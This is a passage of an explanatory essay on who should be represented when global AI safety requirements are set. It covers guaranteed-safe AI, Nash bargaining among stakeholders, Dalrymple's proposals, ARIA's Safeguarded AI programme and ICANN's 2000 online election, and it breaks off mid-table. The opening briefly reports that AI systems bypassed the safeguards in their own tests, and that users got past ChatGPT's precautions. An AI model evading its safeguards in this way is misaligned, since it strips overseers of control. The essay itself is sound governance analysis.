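# Individuals, nations or organizations: who should be represented when safety requirements for AI are set for the whole world

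## What a global AI specification is and who could be a party to it

A global AI specification is a formal or legal statement of what powerful AI systems must and must not do, meant to hold in every country. A formal specification consists of mathematics that a computer can check, while a legal one resembles a treaty or a technical standard. No specification of either kind binds the whole world today, though many people have called for one. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). A year later, after AI systems had bypassed the safeguards in their own tests, a group of national leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier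 AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). More than 20 leaders backed mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a "globally inclusive" framework within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

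President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country was wholly opposed to any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

If the refusal softened and drafting began, somebody would have to take part. A party is a person, state or organization whose interests count in the decision in their own right. The seating is the rule that determines who the parties are and how many votes, or how much weight, each one has. It is easiest to see whether seating changes the content of the rules, or only their prestige, by looking at the most exact kind of specification anyone has proposed.

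### Guaranteed-safe AI

The red-lines letter asked for lines that are "clear and verifiable" (quoted in Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a strict form of verification. It uses the name "guaranteed-safe AI" for a family of proposals in which a verifier shows, with a stated probability, that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world. The researchers object that ordinary testing reveals only the failures testers happen to find. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months, but users got past its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want a numerical estimate of safety supported by an argument, closer to what engineers provide for aircraft and nuclear plants.

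Suppose an AI system runs a power grid, deciding minute by minute which plants to start and which lines to switch. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the grid and its surroundings, including how lines heat up, how demand changes with the weather, where the repair crews are, and how likely a given action is to electrocute a worker. The *safety specification* is a condition on what happens in that model, for instance that the grid must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring anyone in a given year. The *verifier* is a program that takes the AI system, the model and the condition, and calculates an upper bound on that probability. If the bound is 1 in 25,000, the AI system passes because the bound is below the limit.

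If the limit were 1 in 100,000 instead, the same controller, with the same proof, would fail. The right limit depends on how much risk of injury people will accept for cheaper or steadier power. No proof can settle this, because the limit is one of its premises. The formal definition in the 2024 paper leaves the choice open. A specification gives each system a score between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates the score, and the system qualifies if the result lies in "some permissible set". Choosing that set is a matter for society, and Dalrymple and colleagues write only that the risk criteria should "ideally be determined by collective deliberation".

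Deciding what counts as "injuring" someone requires another judgement. In one sketch of a definition, an event harms someone, roughly, if it causes an outcome worse than some default level when a different event would have led to a better one. The default is part of the model, so somebody has to choose it. A two-hour blackout falls below the default in a city where the power never fails, but perhaps not in one where it fails most evenings. A global specification needs either one default for both cities or a rule for letting them differ, and people in the two cities may well disagree about which.

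Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether you built the system right, from validation, which checks whether you built the right system. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, uses both terms and describes human disagreement about how AI should behave as "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" that institutions can at best manage, for example by voting. It also concludes that the methods of 2025 could not yet give strong assurances about the most advanced systems. That is a serious obstacle to engineering guaranteed-safe AI, but it makes little difference to the question of who should be a party, because a treaty whose inspectors rely on ordinary tests still has to contain a limit.

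### What the proofs would do for politics

Dalrymple and colleagues claim two political benefits for their approach, one of which is easier democratic oversight. Outsiders can read a concrete specification and object to it, which they can't do with a training procedure that a firm keeps secret. In other safety-critical industries, a developer has to state every assumption behind the claim that a design meets the required threshold, and the regulator or anyone else can challenge each one. This seems right to the extent that the specification is legible, but some of the specifications the paper discusses use neural networks to recognise things like harm, and nobody can audit those networks line by line.

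The other benefit is cooperation between parties who distrust each other. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. A government that trusts neither a foreign firm nor the firm's government could therefore run its own checker on the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which states ratified largely because each could verify that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military purposes.

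The comparison is fair, but it covers only compliance with terms that the parties have already settled. They would also have to agree on the world model, where even a small chance of error at each step adds up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With daily steps and an ε of one in a million, the chance that the model goes wrong at some point in the year could be as high as about 1 in 2,700, whereas the grid's specification allowed 1 in 10,000. A model error would not necessarily injure anybody, but the proof would no longer rule out injury.

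Nora Ammann directs the main public programme in this field, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, Ammann writes that a proof's value depends on which parties are willing to act on it, and that they need good reason to believe the proof is about the system in front of them. The programme began in 2024 with the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international consensus on that less likely, and has redirected the programme towards making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first.

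### Three ways of seating

One could make every human being a party and count them all equally. If AI runs a power grid, for example, people are the ones it can injure and the ones who pay for the electricity. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to the intuition that individuals should have a say in decisions that affect them, and quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". But nobody has ever put a question to eight billion people, and every shortcut (an online vote, a random sample, software that predicts what people would answer) needs an organizer to decide how it is done and to stop one person from posing as many.

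The familiar alternative is to represent states. In the UN General Assembly each member has one vote, so Tuvalu, with around ten thousand inhabitants, counts for as much as India. Governments have courts and inspectors and can send someone to switch off a data centre, which no crowd of individuals can do. This is a strong argument for representing states, and probably the reason most of the appeals of 2026 were addressed to them. However, a government may represent rather few of the people it governs, and any state can decline to join, as the United States has just done. In a variant without equality between states, the few that lead in AI write the terms, which the others can accept or reject.

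The seats could instead go to organizations, both the firms that build AI and civil-society groups, such as charities, unions and human rights associations, that press for interests the firms and governments might neglect. Firms know how their systems fail, and they would have to carry out whatever the specification requires. On 9 November 2026, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies jointly pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, as Teige (2026) reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. Teige argues that the heaviest obligation falls on those who build the models, though the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued the same day, still uses the language of states, referring to progress "for our nations". The objection to including firms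 is that they would be helping to write the rules that bind them. President Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". Organizations could also take part as observers, who may attend, and sometimes speak or submit text, but may not vote. Non-state organizations gain entry to an intergovernmental process through accreditation.

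### Counting, speaking and weighing

Arguments about who should be represented tend to confuse three questions: whose interests count, who speaks for them, and how much weight each voice has. Hardly anyone would deny that a six-year-old's safety counts, but she can't negotiate an acceptable failure probability for an AI system, so a parent, a children's ombudsman or a foreign minister has to speak for her. Her weight might be one share in eight billion, a small fraction of her country's single vote, or nothing if companies set the requirements among themselves. Someone who says the UN represents everybody and someone who says it represents governments may both be right, because the first is talking about whose interests count and the second about who speaks for them.

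Baum's division is nearly the same. Designers of any collective choice must settle *standing* (who is included), *measurement* (how to find out what each of them values) and *aggregation* (how to combine the results). Standing is hard to settle, partly because it means deciding whether to count children, when about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and future generations, who could vastly outnumber the living. Baum argues that the process itself cannot decide such matters, because it cannot start until they are decided. Women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. A world conference on AI could likewise vote on who may vote, but someone would first have to decide whom to invite.

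*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the "stakeholder population", everyone an AI system affects, and describes the options when asking them all is infeasible. One can draw a representative sample, let the stakeholders elect representatives, or let each hand their say to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. Small children and animals need other people to represent them in any case.

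Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which the same 23 voters, each counted once and speaking for themselves, get a different winner under each of three rules for combining their rankings. Four voters rank A first, then B, then C; four say A, C, B; nine say B, C, A; four say C, A, B; and two say C, B, A. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. If instead the option with the fewest first places is eliminated and its voters move to their next choice, C is eliminated and A beats B by 12 to 11. A third method compares the options in pairs. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no option beats both of the others. The method then ignores the narrowest majority, which is A's over B, and B wins.

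### The bargaining formula

Voting works best with a short list of options. A limit on injuries can take any value, and parties can settle on one between their preferred limits, so bargaining theory is a natural tool. Other rules include the random dictator, under which one party, drawn with equal probability, chooses the outcome. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six ARIA-funded teams on the social side of the programme, including one led by Markus Brill at Warwick that studies how to aggregate safety preferences.

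The standard solution goes back to the mathematician John Nash. It needs a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if no agreement is reached. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. A *bargaining weight* is the exponent on a party's gain in that product, and a larger weight pulls the outcome towards that party. In symbols, the parties choose the outcome x that achieves

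$$\max_x \; \prod_i \,(u_i(x) - d_i)^{w_i}$$

where u_i(x) is how well party i does under x, d_i is what it gets without a deal and w_i is its weight. Only outcomes that leave nobody below their d_i are allowed.

The formula multiplies the parties' gains, so the product is zero if any party gains nothing. It therefore avoids deals that leave someone out whenever there is a deal in which everyone gains. Multiplying also works when the parties have no common unit of well-being. If one party multiplies all its scores by ten, every product grows by the same factor, and the outcome with the highest product doesn't change.

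Suppose two countries, North and South, share the AI-run grid and bargain over the yearly limit on the probability of injury, somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. North wants cheap power, so it scores the strictest limit at 0 and the loosest at 100. South has the dangerous lines, so it scores the strictest limit at 100 and the loosest at 0. Each tenfold change in the limit moves the two scores by a third of the scale in opposite directions, so they always add up to 100. If the talks fail, North runs its own half of the grid, which is worth 20 to it, and South gets 0.

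With equal weights, the product is (North's score − 20) × South's score. A 50–50 outcome gives 30 × 50 = 1,500. The maximum is 40 × 40 = 1,600, when North scores 60 and South scores 40. On the grid, this outcome corresponds to a limit of about 1 in 16,000.

South might instead have a weight of 3, perhaps because it has three times as many people and each person is a party. If everyone within a country has the same scores, thirty million equal factors against ten million are equivalent to exponents of 3 and 1. With these weights, the best outcome shifts to 40 for North and 60 for South, where the product is 20 × 60³ = 4,320,000, compared with 2,560,000 for the old deal. The limit tightens to about 1 in 63,000, so the controller from earlier, with its proven ceiling of 1 in 25,000, is allowed to run under equal weights but not under these.

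If North's fallback had been 0, equal weights would have led to 50–50 and a limit of about 1 in 32,000, which the controller also fails to meet.

This assumes that someone knows the scores. North would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how well it could manage alone, and neither government has asked its citizens what they would pay to avoid an injury. Ammann lists this as one of the programme's open questions and wants bargaining solutions that still work when information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is partial or uncertain.

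## Guaranteed-safe AI proposals to bargain on behalf of every person

Nash's formula works for two countries, and mathematically it works just as well for eight billion people. David Dalrymple, known online as "davidad", has proposed using it that way. He is the first-named author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme before Nora Ammann. His description of the parties has changed since 2022, from unspecified "stakeholders" to all citizens and, by 2026, to the companies that buy AI services.

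### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple outlined his first plan, the Open Agency Architecture, in 2022. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which he proofread, explains it in plainer terms. Under the plan, AI systems of roughly human ability would help scientists write a formal model of the world. Engineers would then train a more powerful system inside the model, prove that it stayed within certain limits, and run it in the real world for perhaps a week at a time. Its job would be to end the period in which somebody else could release a dangerous AI.

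Dalrymple proposed that language models called "elicitors" help people state, in the language of the world model, what they want from such a system. Most of these wishes would be prohibitions, such as a ban on raising anybody's chance of dying. Other language models would look for situations in which the AI respects every prohibition but people are still unhappy, so that people could add what they had forgotten. Training would produce several candidate policies, which are rules for what the AI does in each situation. A program called the bargaining solver would then calculate how well each stakeholder could expect to do under each policy, and pick one.

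The solver would pick from the *Pareto frontier*, the set of policies that can't be improved for one party without making them worse for another. Dalrymple would also let each stakeholder bring its own world model. In the example of the shared power grid, South might think that its lines fail in hot weather more often than North's engineers think they do, and each country would score the policies by its own model. The parties would then not have to agree on the facts before they bargain. But they might make a bad deal, approving a policy only because each country expects the other's half of the grid to suffer the blackouts, when at least one of them is wrong.

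In an annex to the 2023 account, Dalrymple wrote that anyone who adopted the plan would have to say "something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders", and he suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. Kolly and Segerie listed more possible stakeholders, including countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies, generations and future people. They also asked how each stakeholder would be represented and weighted, and how anyone would measure its gains and losses. The choice of stakeholders affects how much representation each person gets. If countries and religions both had seats, a Catholic citizen of the Philippines would be represented twice, while a stateless atheist would not be represented at all.

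The roadmap in the same annex relies on AI companies to commit themselves by 2028 at the latest, and on an international consortium to build the system, with a target of 2029. Executives and officials would therefore have to carry out the plan, regardless of who the stakeholders were.

### "All citizens"

In August 2023 Dalrymple published *A list of core AI safety problems*, with his solution to each. The last of the 13 problems is ethical. He wrote that anyone proposing a worldwide intervention to end the danger from AI must make it "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and no one worse off. Dalrymple wanted people to be better off "by their own lights" and also from a "depersonalized well-being perspective", which presumably means by some common measure of how well a life is going.

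His one-sentence solution is to accept differing models and specifications from all stakeholders and search for the Nash bargaining solution relative to a random dictator. He refers to "citizens" when describing the problem but "stakeholders" when describing the solution, and the stakeholders he mentions include engineers and governments, who need to "feel good about what they are working on". These groups may not want the same things as citizens, since a government could like a plan that many of its citizens hate.

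The random dictator does a lot of work here. In the bargain over the grid, North's ability to manage alone earned it better terms. Dalrymple replaces such real fallbacks with what each person could expect from an imaginary lottery for dictator, in which everybody holds one ticket. A group with two-thirds of the people therefore holds two-thirds of the tickets, and being strong enough to go it alone earns nobody anything. (Anyone who managed to register under a thousand names would hold a thousand tickets.)

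### The moral case for persons

Philosophers argued for counting persons equally long before anyone proposed doing it with AI. Thomas Pogge, in *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* (1992), holds that human beings are the ultimate units of moral concern, that every living person has this status equally, and that everyone must respect it, foreigners as well as compatriots. In his view, nations, tribes and religions matter only because they matter to their members. A global AI specification that is good for a state but bad for nearly everyone who lives there would therefore be a bad specification.

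One could accept Pogge's premise and still have governments do the bargaining, provided that they really do speak for their people. Pogge wanted the people significantly affected by a decision to have a roughly equal opportunity to influence it, and he was content for them to do so through elected delegates. He opposed a world state and wanted to spread sovereignty over several levels, from the neighbourhood to the world.

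John Rawls took the other side in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he imagined representatives of whole peoples, rather than individuals, choosing the principles of international law. He chose peoples because treating everyone in the world as a free and equal citizen already assumes a liberal view of politics, which some decent societies don't hold. This disagreement has practical consequences for AI. If a society decides important questions through elders or clergy, surveying its members individually overrides that arrangement, though some members would welcome the change.

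Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the individualist view to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would work this out for each person and act only where the results largely agree, and it should take less agreement to stop something than to start it. One of his reasons was that groups would be less likely to fight over who builds the AI first if it serves everybody whoever builds it.

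Yudkowsky's proposal goes beyond counting votes because the AI has to predict wishes that nobody has expressed yet. Dalrymple thought this too hard to attempt first. The Open Agency Architecture was meant to prevent catastrophe for a while, leaving time to work on problems like Yudkowsky's. People would state their present wishes, and the solver would work with those.

### Two farmers and a fisherman

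Suppose an AI system manages a reservoir for two farmers and a fisherman. Plan X sends the summer's water to the fields, which is worth 1 to each farmer and 0 to the fisherman. Plan Y leaves the water in the river, which is worth 1 to the fisherman and 0 to each farmer. Plan Z splits the water and is worth 0.7 to each of them.

A random dictator would choose X two times in three and Y one time in three, so each farmer can expect 2/3 and the fisherman 1/3. Plan Z beats this for all three, but the farmers only go from 0.67 to 0.70, while the fisherman more than doubles his score. The Nash solution corrects the imbalance by mixing in some of X. If the AI picks X with probability p and otherwise Z, each farmer can expect 0.7 + 0.3p and the fisherman 0.7 − 0.7p, and the solution is the p that achieves

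$$\max_p \; \left(0.7+0.3p-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2\left(0.7-0.7p-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

with a square because there are two farmers. The best p is about 0.31. With a lottery of 31% X and 69% Z, each farmer can expect 0.79 and the fisherman 0.48. If they would rather not gamble with the harvest, they could run plan X in about three summers out of ten, which comes to much the same.

If a border separates the farmers from the fisherman and each of the two countries gets one seat, the random dictator becomes a coin toss, worth 1/2 to each country. The countries' positions are symmetric, and Z wins outright. The farmers fall from 0.79 to 0.70 and the fisherman rises from 0.48 to 0.70, although nobody's preferences have changed.

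Giving each state a seat protects the fisherman only because a border happens to separate him from the people who outnumber him, so it does not protect minorities in general. If all three lived in one country whose government followed the majority, the government would ask for X and the fisherman would get nothing.

The imaginary lottery matters as much as who is represented. If the fisherman owns the sluice gate, he gets plan Y and a score of 1 without a deal. No deal can give him more, and if he bargains from his real position, the farmers get 0. Dalrymple's method would treat the farmers far better, but the fisherman has no selfish reason to take part in it. The countries and firms that lead in AI are in the fisherman's position, or at least believe they are. This is probably the most serious practical objection to bargaining on behalf of every person, and making the formula fairer strengthens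 the objection.

### The heretics

A reader commenting on *A list of core AI safety problems* raised a moral objection. Some people throughout history have believed that heretics deserve eternal torment, and a superintelligence would be very good at tormenting people. The commenter argued that if such a fanatic has even a small chance of becoming dictator, everyone else will accept ugly terms to avoid it, so a tiny minority could dominate the outcome. The commenter had made the same argument about a version of Yudkowsky's proposal in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the parties fail to agree, and thought the result would be far worse than extinction.

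The commenter is right that a tiny minority can dominate, as long as the AI could do something horrible enough. Imagine a thousand people, one of them a fanatic. A good future is worth 1 to each of the other 999 and 0 to the fanatic. A mild persecution is worth −10 to each of the others and 0.5 to the fanatic. The worst the AI could do is worth minus one billion to each of the others and 1 to the fanatic. Since the fanatic wins the lottery one time in a thousand, each of the others can expect about minus one million from it. A score of −10 is far better than that, and the Nash solution is mild persecution for certain. If the worst were minus one million, the solution would be a 91% chance of the good future and a 9% chance of mild persecution. The fanatic therefore gets more by having crueller wishes, which is a strange property for a fair rule.

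Dalrymple replied that the random dictator was only ever meant to choose among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence, meaning futures that leave no one worse off. This rules out both the persecution and the torment, since they would leave the heretics worse off, which answers the objection as the commenter first put it.

The same restriction changes ordinary bargains. Suppose that before the AI arrived, each of the three people at the reservoir had a score of 0.2. A farmer who wins the lottery can no longer demand plan X every summer, because the fisherman must end up with at least 0.2. The farmer can demand X in at most about 71% of summers, with Z in the rest, and a fisherman who wins faces the corresponding limit on Y. These limits reduce the share of X in the Nash solution from 31% to 22% and raise the score of the fisherman, who has the fewest allies, from 0.48 to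 0.54.

The commenter accepted the correction and made a second argument, in which Gregg and Jeff are both outraged by any AI that makes a heretic's life better. They define heresy differently, and everyone on earth, including Gregg and Jeff, is a heretic to at least one of them. Improving anyone's life therefore makes Gregg or Jeff worse off by his own standards, so there are no Pareto improvements for the dictator to choose from.

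The logic is sound, but it assumes that no offer could win over Gregg and Jeff. If Gregg would put up with happy heretics in return for a cure for his daughter's illness, he would be better off on balance, and at least that obstacle would disappear. Most people make trades like this, but the commenter needs only two people in eight billion who won't. If one person in a billion were like Gregg, the chance that humanity contains nobody like him would be about 1 in 3,000. If leaders were no different from other people, the chance that none of the 193 leaders of UN member states is like him would be more than 99.9999%. A rule that lets any party block the result gets harder to satisfy with every party you add, which is an argument for giving seats to states.

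One response is to ignore some preferences. The economist John Harsanyi counted everyone's well-being equally but excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice. Dalrymple's "depersonalized" measure would have a similar effect, since Gregg is no poorer or sicker when his neighbour recovers. However, Dalrymple also wanted people to be better off by their own standards, and Gregg doesn't consider himself better off when his neighbour recovers.

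The words "as close as possible" offer another way out. A plan that helps eight billion people and outrages two is surely close to a Pareto improvement, so the rule in Dalrymple's reply may be stricter than his original list. But somebody would then have to weigh Gregg's outrage against other people's gains, and one attraction of the Nash formula was that it didn't require comparing one person's well-being with another's.

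A third possibility is to exclude people like Gregg from the bargain, and the commenter gave another example relevant to this. Bob thinks half of humanity are heretics and wants them punished, while Dave wants the average person to live as well as possible. If Bob and Dave are the only parties, Bob won't sign without punishment and Dave will sign anything that raises the average enough, so every deal they can reach makes half of humanity much better off and the other half much worse off. If the heretics were also parties, Dalrymple's floor would rule out all of these deals. A rule for who may take part would therefore have to distinguish excluding a few fanatics from excluding the people they hate.

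As a remedy, the commenter proposed giving each person some influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. This would work something like a right to privacy, in that Bob's views about how Steve should live would count only if Steve cooperated. The commenter admitted the idea was very underspecified. It is similar to the prohibitions that the Open Agency Architecture started with, many of which Dalrymple wanted to express as boundaries around each person that the AI must not cross.

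### What ARIA paid for

Dalrymple took the idea to ARIA, which backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. In *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, Heitzig (2024) told a mailing list of social choice researchers that the programme's thesis mentioned their field and that Dalrymple wanted to work with them. One aim was to help diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks and to find bargaining solutions for AI systems with several objectives. Dalrymple's reason was that a recipe for making AI obey any specification is dangerous if the people it affects had no part in writing the specification.

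But Dalrymple considered far fewer parties when he asked whether the world would adopt the approach. His original thesis contains a two-player game in which each player chooses between safe designs and mainstream AI. Safe designs make a ruinous accident less likely but earn less for some years. The thesis expresses this loss as the fraction of mainstream AI's value that a safe design retains. Suppose safe designs earn 16.9% as much as mainstream AI for ten years and the same as mainstream AI after that. At an interest rate of 5.33%, those ten years make up about 40% of the total value in today's money. A player who chooses safe designs keeps 16.9% of that and all of the remaining 60%, or about 66% overall.

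The players' beliefs about the costs determine what kind of game they are playing. According to the thesis, people in 2024 thought that the research would take about 30 years, and that safe systems would earn about 3% as much as mainstream AI in the meantime. Given those beliefs, each player prefers mainstream AI whatever the other does. The programme was meant to change what they believed. If the players came to think that the research would take 13 years and that safe systems would earn 6% as much, the game would become a "stag hunt", in which each player does best to choose safety if it expects the other to do the same.

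Dalrymple doesn't say who the "strategic players" are, but only a government or a very large firm could be one. Such players could still bargain on behalf of all citizens, because a treaty can serve people who don't sign it. But the model assumes that if the design is safe, the loser of the race gets at least 99% of what the winner gets. Dalrymple justifies this by saying that a safe design would be multilateral. This means the players have already arranged to share the benefits almost equally before the game starts, which is the hard part. Even if two governments split the benefits equally, the fisherman may get nothing from his government.

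In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams, for up to 18 months, for work on the social side of the programme. It set aside another £1 million for studying the effects on society later. In its call for proposals, ARIA asked how people could deliberate about acceptable risk and which bargaining solutions could handle "irreconcilable differences" in goals and risk tolerance, citing the paper on social choice by Conitzer and colleagues. It also suggested borrowing the societal risk curve from nuclear power and aviation, which plots how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. For the power grid, such a curve might allow an accident that kills one person once every thousand years, and one that kills a hundred people only once every million years. People who would accept the same average number of deaths may draw very different curves, because some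 dread a single large disaster much more than many small ones. A single limit on injuries, like the one North and South bargained over, cannot reflect this difference.

ARIA wanted the work to serve "humanity at large", but it required most projects to spend more than half of their money and staff time in Britain. This rule is normal for a British agency, and researchers in Britain can still study people elsewhere.

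Of the six teams ARIA chose, Markus Brill's has the task closest to Dalrymple's original idea, because it aims to combine preferences into specifications that a gatekeeper AI could enforce. Its members include Heitzig and Niclas Boehmer. Aviv Ovadya's team at the AI & Democracy Foundation works on how people could deliberate about specifications. The other four study AI that follows the law, better formal models of society, the governance of AI research organizations, and ways to verify safety without revealing private information.

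A later paper that Boehmer co-wrote shows how far this research has moved from a single worldwide bargain. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat a finished AI system as a voting rule, which takes in people's preferences and produces a choice, so that one can test it for fairness as one would a voting rule. They also want people to decide collectively at each stage of development, starting with whether to build the system at all, then what data to train it on and what it should learn to aim for.

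Bachmann and colleagues use "stakeholders" to mean everyone an AI system affects, which sounds like Dalrymple's "all citizens". Although they start from individuals, they accept that advocacy groups, civil-society organizations or regulators may sometimes speak for the public, because most people aren't experts in machine learning. They also expect some groups to deserve more weight at some stages than at others, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide on the weights. This is sensible, but someone has to choose the council's members, and they leave questions about institutions to others.

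The teams also lost an important potential user of their work. ARIA had planned to fund a single organization to train the programme's AI systems, and its call for proposals had invited the teams to design decision-making rules that this organization could write into its bylaws. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the competition for the money because ordinary AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann hopes the specifications will end up "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Yudkowsky wanted something similar in 2004, except that in Ammann's version people do the reflecting themselves.

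### Dalrymple after ARIA

Dalrymple, who is now a technical adviser to the programme according to ARIA, no longer believes the premise of his original plan. In July 2026 he told Nathan Labenz, in Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 had assumed that governments would coordinate and make every player with dangerous amounts of computing power use AI safely. He dropped that assumption after Reuters reported that China was running a crash programme to replace the chip-making machines it cannot buy from the Dutch company ASML. He thinks China's leaders now have enough reason to expect success that an agreement to slow down makes no sense for them, whether or not the effort succeeds.

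He still thinks the United States and China could agree to keep the most dangerous abilities of AI models away from the public. He would like both countries to stop releasing models that anyone can download and modify, and to offer models only behind filters that block dangerous requests. The agreement would be between the two states, and he doesn't mention a bargain among their citizens.

For the longer term, Dalrymple hopes for a coalition of well-behaved AI systems that can prove things to one another and defend people against rogue ones. He thinks its governing council should have between 5 and 31 centres of power, because it must be able to agree on changes to global norms, and that the UN has too many members for this and a dictatorship too few. These numbers come from a calculation he did three or four years earlier and never wrote up, and he says he has forgotten the details, so they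 deserve little weight. The AI systems on the council would represent different cultures, languages and religious traditions. They would also come from several developers, so that one company's mistake in training could not corrupt a majority.

Dalrymple told Labenz that the coalition members who matter most are those who buy AI services and send their AI agents to join, a decentralized group that is "weighted by wealth". This is very different from giving each person one lottery ticket. Suppose the fisherman at the reservoir is eight times as rich as each farmer, and that wealth determines both the lottery tickets and the bargaining weights. The Nash solution becomes 64% plan Y and 36% plan Z. The fisherman's score rises to 0.89, while the farmers, still two-thirds of the people, get 0.25 each. Dalrymple doesn't propose using the formula this way, and he expects the coalition to be generous,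 but under the old proposal the farmers didn't have to rely on anyone's generosity.

Dalrymple has less reason to care who is represented because he has changed his mind about ethics. Yudkowsky, as Dalrymple understands him, thinks a mind could reach any of millions of coherent sets of values by reflection, and that we should preserve ours because it is ours. Dalrymple believes that there are facts about what is good, and that a mind that starts with roughly decent values and reflects long enough will find them. If Dalrymple is right, it matters little whose values an AI starts from, as long as they are decent, because reflection will lead it to the same values. If Yudkowsky is right, whoever sets the starting values permanently determines the result, so everybody has a reason to insist on being represented.

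Dalrymple's main evidence is his own long conversations with recent AI models, which strike him as increasingly wise. He warns listeners not to change their views much because of his conviction, since they haven't had those conversations themselves. He puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at under 5%, and one of the five ways it could happen is that he is wrong about where reflection leads. He also sees a 20 to 30% chance that power will become concentrated enough to make the future somewhat dystopian.

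## Two worldwide online votes: ICANN in 2000 and Facebook in 2009–2012

Giving every person one lottery ticket or one vote requires someone to distribute them. Nobody has done this for all of humanity, but two organizations have let individuals in almost any country vote on how to run a global technical system. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, held one election in 2000, and Facebook held three votes between 2009 and 2012, after which each gave up the practice.

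ICANN is a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses, work that others had previously done under contract to the US government. Much of this work is engineering, but ICANN also decides which new endings to add alongside .com and .org, and how to settle disputes between trademark owners and people who registered a name first. These questions can't be decided on engineering grounds alone, just as the acceptable number of injuries from a power grid can't. ICANN's original structure therefore gave nine seats on its 19-member board to technical and commercial groups and nine, the "at-large" seats, to representatives of ordinary users.

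For two years the board couldn't decide how users would fill their seats. In August 1999 it wanted them to elect a council that would pick the directors. After protests at a meeting in Cairo in March 2000, it agreed to let users elect five directors directly, one for each region of the world, and to study the result before filling the other four seats. The committee that designed the election rejected a single worldwide ballot. According to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*, ICANN's bylaws required a director from every region, and candidates from Africa and Latin America, where few people were online, would probably have lost. The Carter Center, an American organization that observes elections, monitored the vote, and its observer had also sat on the committee.

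### Registering by email and by post

Anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could join for free. Applicants filled in a form on ICANN's website between February and July 2000. ICANN emailed each of them a member number and a password, and posted a letter with a PIN. To activate their membership, applicants had to enter all three on the website by 8 September. From 1 to 10 October, members ranked the candidates (up to seven) in their region. If nobody had a majority, the software eliminated the weakest candidates one by one until somebody did.

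ICANN (2000) published these figures for each region:

| Region | Registered | Activated | Voted | Voters as share of activated members | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 321 | 130 | 40.5% | Nii Quaynor (Ghana) |
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 93,782 | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% | Masanobu Katoh (Japan) |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% | Andy Mueller-Maguhn (Germany) |
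| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% | Ivan Moura Campos (Brazil) |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% | Karl Auerbach (United States) |
| World | 158,593 | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% | |

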